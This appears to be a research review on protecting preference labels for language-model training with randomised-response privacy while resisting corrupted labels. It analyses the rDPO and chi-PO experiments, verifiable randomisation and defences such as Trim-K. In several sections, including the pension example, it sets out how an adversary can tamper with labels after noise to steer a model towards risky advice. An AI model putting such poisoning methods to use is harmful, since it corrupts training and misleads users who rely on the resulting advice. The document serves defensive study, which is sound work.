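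A second test, on a dataset of opinions from different countries, is more informative because it includes stronger privacy. Qi and colleagues trained a model to match the distribution of human answers and scored the similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. Training without privacy raised the score from 0.69 to 0.84. With randomised response, the score reached 0.75 at ε = 1 and 0.84 at ε = 5. At ε = 1, randomised response changes more than half of the answers to a four-option question, which pulls the distribution towards equal shares for each option. Qi and colleagues did not correct the training loss for this, so debiasing might recover some of the lost similarity.

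## What do the experiments show?

Two papers use a language model to test whether corrupting preference labels does more damage after privacy noise is added than before. In both, models did better when the corruption came first. However, both papers use the same small synthetic dataset, and the number of wrong labels can explain most of the difference. A third paper compares training losses under privacy noise alone. Xingyu Zhou is an author of all three, so none is an independent replication.

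### The finance experiment

The paper on linear models also contains a test on a neural network, GPT2-large. Zhou and colleagues used their 1,697 financial scenarios and counted the cautious answer as the true preference in each one. They fine-tuned GPT2-large on the cautious answers to get a starting model, then trained it with rDPO for one pass through 85 per cent of the comparisons. They kept 10 per cent, about 170 prompts, for testing. For each test prompt, Llama 3 70B compared the trained model's answer with the starting model's. The win rate is the share of test prompts on which the trained model won, so 50 per cent means no improvement.

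In the *Square χPO* paper, Zhou and colleagues repeated the test at ε = 0.5 and a corruption level of 10 per cent. They used χPO, which does not correct for privacy noise, and Square χPO, which does. The table gives average win rates over five random seeds, with standard deviations. The last column gives the standard error of the gap, calculated from those deviations.

| Method | Corruption-first | Privacy-first | Gap | Standard error |
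|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO, ε = 1 | 69.6 ± 5.1 | 65.4 ± 5.0 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| rDPO, ε = 0.5 | 64.4 ± 2.8 | 58.6 ± 2.6 | 5.8 | 1.7 |
| χPO, ε = 0.5 | 64.2 ± 3 | 59.8 ± 2 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Square χPO, ε = 0.5 | 67.0 ± 5 | 60.0 ± 2 | 7.0 | 2.4 |

The *Square χPO* paper gives win rates in per cent but prints their deviations as 0.02 to 0.05. The deviations are almost certainly fractions, so the table converts them to percentage points. With 170 prompts, one changed verdict moves a run's win rate by 0.6 points, so five runs could not differ by only a few hundredths of a point.

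With five runs in each order, a gap must be at least 2.3 times its standard error to be statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. The three gaps at ε = 0.5 meet this threshold, but the gap at ε = 1 does not. Zhou and colleagues also observe that rDPO's gap widens as ε falls, as the theory predicts, but the increase is only 1.6 points, with a standard error of 3.6.

These standard errors reflect differences between seeds but not the choice of test prompts. For a single run, judging only 170 prompts adds a standard error of almost 4 points. Some of this error cancels when both orders are judged on the same prompts.

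### Counting the wrong labels

Zhou and colleagues simulate noise and tampering with a marker for each comparison, which is 1 if the label is wrong and 0 if it is right. Privacy noise switches the marker with probability p = 1/(e^ε + 1), whatever its value. Corruption sets the marker to 1 with probability α. A label therefore ends up wrong with probability

- α(1 − p) + (1 − α)p in the corruption-first order
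- α + (1 − α)p in the privacy-first order.

The two orders' shares of wrong labels differ by αp, the share of labels that the adversary falsifies and the noise then corrects in the corruption-first order. With α = 10 per cent and ε = 1, 31.5 per cent of labels are wrong in the corruption-first data and 34.2 per cent in the privacy-first data. At ε = 0.5, the figures are 40.2 and 44.0 per cent. Among 1,442 training comparisons, the privacy-first order adds about 39 wrong labels at ε = 1 and 54 at ε = 0.5. Zhou and colleagues mention this surplus.

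The privacy-first and corruption-first datasets differ only in their share of wrong labels, because those labels fall on random comparisons in both. At ε = 0.5, privacy-first data with 10 per cent corruption have the same distribution as corruption-first data with 25.4 per cent corruption.

The next table lists all the rDPO results by share of wrong labels. The rows without corruption come from a separate test of privacy noise alone.

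| Setting | Wrong labels | rDPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 1, corruption-first | 31.5% | 69.6 ± 5.1 |
| ε = 1, privacy-first | 34.2% | 65.4 ± 5.0 |
| ε = 0.5, no corruption | 37.8% | 65.8 ± 5.6 |
| ε = 0.5, corruption-first | 40.2% | 64.4 ± 2.8 |
| ε = 0.5, privacy-first | 44.0% | 58.6 ± 2.6 |
| ε = 0.1, no corruption | 47.5% | 59.0 ± 4.7 |

The win rate falls almost steadily as the share of wrong labels rises, whatever mixture of noise and tampering produced them. The two exceptions are differences of 0.4 points.

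Late tampering leaves more wrong labels in the simulation because no later noise dilutes it, which is also why it does more damage in the theory. But this surplus makes the result easy to predict, since any method that learns less from worse labels will show a gap. χPO shows one even though it has no debiasing step that could amplify false labels. The experiment therefore confirms the direction of the effect for a neural network but does not measure the factor c(ε).

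The kind of corruption matters too. These tests used a form of Huber corruption that picked comparisons at random but always set the label to the wrong answer, which in this dataset is always the risky one. If the corruption had instead flipped each selected label, the gap should have disappeared. None of these tests includes the strong adversary from the linear theorems.

### Why the gap is not a bias floor

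Before noise or corruption, every label in the finance data favours the cautious answer, so the model only has to learn that one preference, and 10 per cent corruption never reverses it. After debiasing, the corruption-first labels imply on average that 90 per cent of people prefer the cautious answer. The privacy-first labels imply 84 per cent at ε = 1 and 75 per cent at ε = 0.5.

Even 75 per cent would be enough with unlimited labels and training. At the experiment's β = 0.1, a fully trained rDPO model would multiply the odds of the cautious answer against the risky one by about 47,000, so models trained on either order would almost always give cautious advice. The observed gap probably reflects how far one pass of about 180 training steps moved the model, rather than a bias floor, which is error that would remain as labels accumulate. Zhou and colleagues could not have detected such a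 floor because they used only one dataset size.

Different settings would make the simulation more revealing. Privacy-first labels favour the risky answer once more than half of them are wrong, which takes 19.7 per cent corruption at ε = 0.5 but only 4.8 per cent at ε = 0.1. At any ε, corruption-first labels favour it only if the adversary controls more than half of them. With 10 per cent corruption at ε = 0.1, 52.8 per cent of the privacy-first labels would be wrong, against 48.0 per cent of the corruption-first labels. In theory, privacy-first training would then make the model more reckless than it was before training, while corruption-first training would still make it slightly more cautious. A small test set could reveal these opposite changes more easily than a gap of a few points.

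### The starting model and the judge

The fine-tuning stage used the true labels, because it trained GPT2-large on the cautious answer to every scenario. Noise and tampering therefore affected only the second stage, after the model had already been trained on the answers honest people prefer. The damage would probably be larger if the first stage had also relied on the received labels. Using the true labels also means the complete procedure does not satisfy local label privacy.

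The dataset is also a poor stand-in for private preferences because some labels mostly record which answer is better. In one scenario, about saving $5,000 for a data visualisation course, the preferred answer is a course with interactive projects and the rejected one is a programme "with limited hands-on training". Hardly anyone would choose the second, whatever their appetite for risk. On pairs like this, a judge could reward the model for general good sense.

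The paper doesn't include the instructions given to Llama 3, the judge, so a win may reflect caution, relevance or fluency. The theory concerns average true reward, which was not calculated in the experiments. The win rates themselves are hard to interpret, although a constant bias in the judge would largely cancel when the two orders are compared.

One result suggests that the win rate depends on more than label quality. Zhou and colleagues report, without giving figures, that randomising the labels at about the rate for ε = 1 and training with rDPO gave better results than training with ordinary DPO on the original labels. They compare the effect to label smoothing and suspect that the noise reduces over-optimisation, in which a model exploits errors in what it has learned. They plan to study the effect on a larger dataset.

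### Privacy noise without tampering

The same paper compares rDPO with ordinary DPO on private labels that nobody has tampered with. At ε = 0.5, rDPO won 65.8 ± 5.6 per cent of comparisons and DPO won 60.4 ± 3.0. At ε = 0.1, the figures were 59.0 ± 4.7 and 55.4 ± 1.1. Both results favour rDPO's debiasing, but each gap is less than twice its standard error.

Weng and colleagues tested whether the choice of corrected loss matters. On the finance data at ε = 0.5, all the win rates they report are between about 64 and 66 per cent. They then used PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of answers with safety labels. They kept the 10,813 pairs with exactly one safe answer, treated that answer as the preferred one, and drew 1,697 pairs to match the size of the finance data. They again fine-tuned GPT2-large on the preferred answers, then trained it with each loss on five differently randomised copies of the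 labels. All three methods used χPO's formula for the implied reward, so only the loss differed.

| Loss, ε = 0.5 | Win rate on PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|
| Private likelihood | 61.45 ± 2.81 |
| Debiased log loss | 61.95 ± 2.50 |
| Square loss | 61.64 ± 2.25 |

The averages lie within half a point of each other, which is consistent with the theory that models trained with any of the three losses learn at the same rate from private labels. With five runs each, however, the experiment could easily miss a true difference of 3 points. Weng and colleagues did not include an uncorrected loss or a model trained on the original labels, so the table cannot show how much the corrections help or how much the privacy noise harms performance.

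The test also did not measure robustness, because the only false labels came from the privacy noise. A difference between the losses would be most likely to appear under an attack. Weng and colleagues say the next experiments should test larger models and more combinations of privacy and corruption. Jiang and colleagues trained larger models on private labels, but did not test tampering.

### An experiment that would test the theory

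A direct test needs an adversary that chooses which labels to change. Suppose 5 per cent of the comparisons in a financial dataset concern pensions, every honest label on those comparisons favours caution, and the adversary controls 1 per cent of all labels. If it changes only pension labels, it can switch a fifth of them from cautious to risky.

If the corruption occurs before the privacy noise is added, 80 per cent of the pension labels still favour caution, and debiasing recovers that figure on average at any ε. If it occurs after the noise at ε = 0.5, it lowers the share of cautious reports on pensions from 62.2 to 42.2 per cent. Debiasing then gives an estimate of 18 per cent, so most people appear to want risky pension advice.

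A language model may or may not learn this. It might treat pensions separately, or it might apply the caution it learns from the other 95 per cent of comparisons to pensions too. The theory cannot predict how strongly a real model generalises from one topic to another.

The attack would barely change the overall win rate, because a test set of 170 prompts would include only eight or nine about pensions. The researchers would need several hundred test prompts on the targeted topic. They could also draw the honest labels from a Bradley-Terry model with a known reward function, and then calculate the suboptimality gap without a judge. They should not train the starting model on the true labels.

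The experiment should then vary ε, for example from 0.5 to 4, and α from zero to 5 per cent. Runs without tampering at each ε would separate the adversary's effect from that of the privacy noise. For this attack, the theory implies that changing 1 per cent of the labels after the noise does as much harm as changing 4.1 per cent before it at ε = 0.5, but only 1.3 per cent at ε = 2. Repeating the runs with more labels would show whether the harm persists, as it should if it is a bias floor. In a control that flips labels at random, it should make no difference whether the flips come before or after the noise.

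Five seeds would be too few to detect small effects. Some win rates in the finance experiment varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5 points. With that much variation, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 3-point gap requires about 44 runs in each order.

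## What can someone who collects preference labels do?

A collector decides who can write to the label file, how much privacy noise to add, how many comparisons each person judges and which training method to use. Access to the file after randomisation deserves attention first, because a false label written there counts c(ε) times as much as one that went through the randomiser. Theorems prove this for simple estimates such as percentages, and small experiments found a difference in the same direction. The claim that this access matters as much for a large deployed model is an inference.

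### Protecting labels after randomisation

In the bank example, each customer's phone can sign its report with a key that the bank has registered. If an intruder later changes the stored label, the signature will no longer be valid. But a signature shows only which phone sent the bit and that nobody has changed it since. A customer who modifies the app can skip the randomiser and sign any bit. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021), in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*, observe that the noise gives such a customer plausible deniability, since an honest phone could have sent either bit.

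Their remedy is verifiable randomised response, which extends a cryptographic protocol from 2004. In outline, for one label at ε = 1:

1. The phone prepares 1,000 sealed entries that it cannot change later. About 731 contain the customer's label and 269 the opposite one.
2. It sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the bank that the proportions are right without revealing which label is the common one.
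3. The bank opens one entry of its choice. The protocol hides the other entries from the bank and hides the bank's choice from the phone.

The customer can no longer skip the noise but can still lie by tapping the worse answer. Kato and colleagues aim only to limit attackers to lying before the noise is added. Suppose fake accounts make up 2 per cent of all accounts and promote an answer that 30 per cent of real customers prefer. According to the formulas Kato and colleagues collect, if the fake accounts lie and then randomise, they raise the answer's estimated share by 1.4 points at any ε. If they send their chosen bit directly, they raise it by 2.6 points at ε = 1 and 4.5 points at ε = 0.5.

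*Efficient Verifiable Differential Privacy with Input Authenticity in the Local and Shuffle Model* (Bontekoe, Asghar and Turkmen, 2024) also presents a way to prevent false inputs, but it works only where a trusted component, such as one in a smart meter or location sensor, signs the raw data before the app can alter it. A phone's operating system could similarly sign a tap on the screen, which would stop malware from changing the label on its way to the randomiser, but the signature could not certify that the customer meant the choice.

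| Attack | Signed reports | Signed reports and verifiable randomisation | Signed taps as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder rewrites stored labels | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| A customer's app skips the randomiser | Not stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| Malware changes a tap before the noise | Not stopped | Not stopped | Stopped |
| A customer taps the worse answer on purpose | Not stopped | Not stopped | Not stopped |

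The protocols of Bontekoe and colleagues let the sender see the randomised result, so a hostile customer might be able to go offline whenever it is unwelcome. At ε = 1, someone who lies in favour of B would abandon about 27 per cent of sessions, and every report that reached the bank would be B, just as if there had been no noise. The 2004 protocol hides the result from the sender to prevent this. A bank that uses the newer protocols should count unfinished sessions for each phone.

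This takes little computing time. Bontekoe and colleagues measured less than 2 seconds per report on the client and at most 7 milliseconds on the server, so 50,000 labels would take the server at most about six minutes. Their measurements used energy and location data, but a one-bit label should be no harder to process.

The bank can assign comparisons at random to limit the harm from customers who deliberately submit false labels. If hostile customers supply 2 per cent of 50,000 labels, random assignment gives them about 2 per cent of the labels on any topic. If they could choose their comparisons, they could put all 1,000 false labels on a topic with 2,500 comparisons, making 40 per cent of that topic's labels false. Random assignment does not protect against an intruder who has access to the whole file.

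### Choosing ε

A collector can set ε from two requirements. The n randomised labels must carry as much information as m labels without noise, and false labels must not move an estimated percentage by more than τ.

- The first requirement means that c(ε) can be at most √(n/m).
- If an adversary can falsify a fraction α of the labels after the noise, the second means that c(ε) can be at most τ/α.

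Let C be the smaller of these two limits. Any ε of at least ln[(C + 1)/(C − 1)] then satisfies both.

With n = 50,000, m = 10,000, α = 2 per cent and τ = 3 percentage points, the first limit is √5, or 2.24, which requires an ε of about 0.96. The second is 1.5, which requires about 1.61, so the collector must choose 1.61. If verifiable randomisation forces all tampering to happen before the noise is added, the false labels move the estimate by 2 points at any ε, so the collector can use 0.96 and give customers stronger privacy. An observer who starts at even odds about a customer's true label can then reach only 72 per cent confidence, compared with 83 per cent at ε = 1.61.

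If half of the false labels enter before the noise and half after it, the combined shift is 1 + c(ε) points, and ε must be about 1.10. If the collector could tolerate only 2 points of late tampering, no value of ε would work, because c(ε) is always above 1. The collector could then only reduce α.

| ε, with 50,000 labels | Equivalent labels without noise | Standard error | Shift from 2% false labels before the noise | Shift from 2% false labels after the noise |
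|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,000 | 0.9 points | 2 points | 8.2 points |
| 1 | 10,700 | 0.5 points | 2 points | 4.3 points |
| 1.61 | 22,200 | 0.3 points | 2 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 29,000 | 0.3 points | 2 points | 2.6 points |
| 4 | 46,500 | 0.2 points | 2 points | 2.1 points |

Collecting more data reduces the error from privacy noise but not the error from tampering, because only the random privacy flips average out. At ε = 1, doubling the dataset would cut the standard error from 0.5 to 0.3 points but leave the shift from late tampering at 4.3 points.

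This assumes that the false share stays at 2 per cent. If an adversary could supply only 1,000 false labels, they would make up 1 per cent of the larger dataset, and the shift would halve. Collecting more labels therefore helps when they come from verified customers, but an open feedback button may also bring in more false ones.

These formulas are proved for a single percentage. Zhou and colleagues' policy bounds contain the same factor c(ε), but their constants are too large for budgeting, so applying the calculation to a language model is an inference. The collector must also guess α. A cautious guess is the share of labels from unverified accounts, and it is worth repeating the calculation with twice that figure.

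### People who label many comparisons

The privacy guarantee covers one label, but professional annotators judge hundreds of comparisons. Qi and colleagues note that under randomised response the guarantee for all n labels from one person is nε. For 100 labels at ε = 1 the total is 100, which gives almost no formal protection. Annotators lose privacy in practice if the questions concern the same trait. At ε = 1, the majority of 20 reports from a consistently cautious person reveals that caution about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a single report.

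Splitting one budget across all the labels is not a practical answer. To keep the total at 1 over 100 labels, each would need ε = 0.01, and a dataset of 50,000 would then carry about as much information as one label without noise. A sharper rule, which Bontekoe and colleagues quote, bounds the total by

ε(e^ε − 1)n + ε√(2n ln(1/δ′)),

where δ′ is a small probability that the guarantee fails. With δ′ = 0.00001, this allows ε = 0.02 per label, and the dataset is worth five labels. At ε = 1 the rule is no help, because its first term alone exceeds the simple sum.

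The collector can instead ask more people for fewer labels each. Asking 5,000 people for 10 labels each, rather than 500 people for 100, cuts each person's total by a factor of ten and leaves the dataset the same size. Limiting how many questions each person answers about any one sensitive subject would help most. More participants also mean more accounts to verify, which makes the advice on tampering harder to follow.

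Removing names from the records makes it harder to combine one person's labels. Bontekoe and colleagues describe a stronger version in which a trusted shuffler mixes the reports before the server sees them. The server can still check that each phone ran the randomiser, but the bank can't look for a suspicious pattern in one customer's reports.

Shuffling also fails if the text identifies the customer. Label privacy does not cover prompts, so a customer's own question about a debt stays readable however small ε is. The simplest precaution is to have everyone judge prompts from a shared pool of public or invented questions. The bank should also assign these prompts at random, because if it matches them to customers, someone who receives only pension questions is probably near retirement. A collector who needs customers' own questions has to protect the text separately, for example with central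 privacy that covers the whole record.

### Training methods that resist false labels

Several training methods try to limit the damage from false labels that get through. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat false labels as rare outliers. They give every comparison its own offset, which is added to the reward difference in favour of the recorded winner, and charge a penalty λ per unit of offset. The best offset has a simple formula:

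max{ln(1/λ − 1) − h, 0},

where h is the recorded winner's estimated lead. Ordinary training pushes the model towards the recorded winner with weight 1 − σ(h). Substituting the offset shows that the method merely caps this weight at λ. At λ = 0.1, the cap applies whenever the model gives the recorded winner less than a 90 per cent chance.

They proved that the squared reward error is at most of order (s + d)/n, where s is the number of false labels and d the number of separate rewards to learn. The error vanishes only if s grows more slowly than n. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO Alignment* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) combines the offsets with pessimism and a penalty on long answers. It also corrects a sign error in the earlier model that kept the probabilities of the two outcomes from summing to one. Its bound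 covers the final policy and matches the usual rate for uncorrupted labels if the true offsets total at most about log n.

Neither theorem shows that the offsets help. An offset is above zero only if the model gives the recorded winner a probability below 1 − λ. Bukharin and colleagues' theorem sets λ, on this scale, to 1, so every offset is zero. Chen and colleagues' theorem requires 1 − λ to be no greater than the lowest probability their reward bound allows, so the offsets are zero there too. Both guarantees therefore hold equally well without the offsets, and the case for using offsets depends on experiments.

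Those experiments show modest gains. Using Llama-2 7B, with Claude 3 Sonnet as the judge, Bukharin and colleagues raised the win rate over the starting model from 59.9 to 64.1 per cent on dialogue and from 57.7 to 62.1 per cent on Reddit summaries. Each figure comes from 800 prompts and has a standard error of about 1.7 points. The method also beat DPO after they flipped labels at random. Chen and colleagues ran their main comparison on a public dataset without adding false labels. Their full method won 7.6 per cent of comparisons against a version of GPT-4, while the offsets alone won 7.0 per cent and ordinary DPO won 6.3 per cent. Chance could explain these differences, since the benchmark has only about 800 prompts.

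*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) lowers each answer's estimated reward according to how rarely people compared it with other answers. A developer can apply this to a finished DPO model by reweighting its answers. The method assumes honest Bradley-Terry labels, so it addresses scarce comparisons, not deliberately corrupted labels. It also needs several comparisons per prompt. If a prompt has only two answers, both receive the same penalty and the reweighting has no effect. In a simulated grid world, the method raised the average return from 0.570 to 0.609. For a language model with half a billion parameters, a related reweighting left accuracy at 58 per cent.

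Only Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, design a method to resist an adversary who picks labels to steer the model. With a log-linear policy, flipping a label changes the gradient by the same amount throughout training, so the learner can compute that amount beforehand from the texts, without trusting any label. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K comparisons where a flip would change the gradient most, where K is an upper limit on the number of false labels. A softer version gives these comparisons less weight instead of removing them.

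With trimming, the gradient on the attacked data provably stays within a fixed distance of the gradient on honest data. But the explicit bound on that distance is never smaller than the one the same argument gives for ordinary DPO, because removing honest comparisons also distorts the gradient. The bound therefore doesn't show whether trimming helps, and this has to be tested by experiment.

Yang and colleagues flipped 30 per cent of the labels in 160,000 Reddit comparisons, then trained linear policies on fixed text features. The table gives the KL divergence of each policy from the one that DPO learns from uncorrupted labels, so lower is better. The "penalty" keeps the parameters close to the starting model. The targeted attack chooses flips that together pull training towards a policy on the opposite side of the starting model.

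| Method | No attack | Random flips | Flips with the largest effect | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| rDPO | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K works very well when the adversary flips exactly the comparisons that Trim-K removes. Only 42 per cent of the targeted attack's flips were among those comparisons, and Trim-K alone then did worse than no defence. WDPO, a method for training data that differ from the conditions of use, had the best result under the targeted attack. However, its distance from the honest policy is almost the same in every column, which would also be true of a model that learned nothing from the labels.

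An attack on 30 per cent of labels is also extreme. In smaller tests on three datasets, with a targeted attack on 5 per cent of labels, Trim-K with the penalty ended about twice as far from the honest policy as ordinary DPO. A collector who expects 2 per cent of labels to be false would probably lose more from this defence than from the attack.

### Do these defences work on randomised labels?

None of the experiments above combines targeted false labels with randomised response. Zhou and colleagues combined noise with falsification in their finance experiments, but they tested losses that correct for noise, without any of these defences. For now, the answer has to be inferred from how the methods work.

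Methods that look for odd labels should do badly. Suppose every honest person prefers the same answer in each of 50,000 comparisons, and an adversary sets 1,000 of the labels to the wrong answer after the privacy noise is added. At ε = 1, the noise makes about 13,200 honest reports favour the wrong answer too, so only 7 per cent of the odd labels are false. Mandal and colleagues' trimmed likelihood, which keeps the best-fitting fraction 1 − α of the labels, would discard 1,000 odd labels, about 70 of them false. Discarding every odd label would be worse, because debiasing the unanimous remainder would give an estimate of 158 per cent for the share of people who prefer the right answer.

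The offset methods have the same difficulty. Their theory assumes that most offsets are zero, but randomised response changes the odds on every comparison that is not evenly split. If 70 per cent of people prefer one answer in each of 50,000 comparisons, the offsets that describe the noise at ε = 1 add up to about 24,000. Chen and colleagues' rate allows a total of the order of log n, and log n is about 11 here.

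Capping can even strengthen a false majority. In the survey example at ε = 0.5, late tampering with 5 per cent of the labels left 50.1 per cent of the reports favouring the wrong answer. With λ = 0.1 and unlimited data, a flexible model trained on those reports would prefer the wrong answer with 90 per cent probability.

Trim-K chooses comparisons by their text, so privacy noise does not affect its choice. But if a learner debiases the labels, each late false label that survives trimming has c(ε) times the effect, and the corresponding part of the bound grows by the same factor. Ahmed and colleagues' penalties depend on how often people compared each answer. Privacy noise does not change those counts, but the learner would have to increase the penalties because the estimates are noisier.

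The dilemma is clearest with rDPO, which came closest to the honest policy under random flips but did worst under the targeted attack, because it multiplied the effect of each false label by 2.5. The random flips, at 30 per cent, are equivalent to randomised response at ε = 0.85. The attack test does not exactly model late tampering, since the honest labels had no noise for rDPO to correct. Still, a collector who adds privacy noise needs this correction even though it amplifies false labels, so keeping false labels out matters more.

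Patterns across many reports reveal more than single labels. The bank could mix in 20 check questions with obvious answers and flag anyone with 13 or more wrong reports. At ε = 1, this would flag about one honest customer in 2,500. It would catch everyone who skips the randomiser and always sends the wrong answer, and 86 per cent of those who always lie but leave the randomiser on. The phone must randomise answers to the check questions like any others, or a hostile customer could recognise them. Someone who lies only about pensions would still pass, and the bank cannot easily write check questions for such subjects, because honest people disagree on the preferences most worth protecting.
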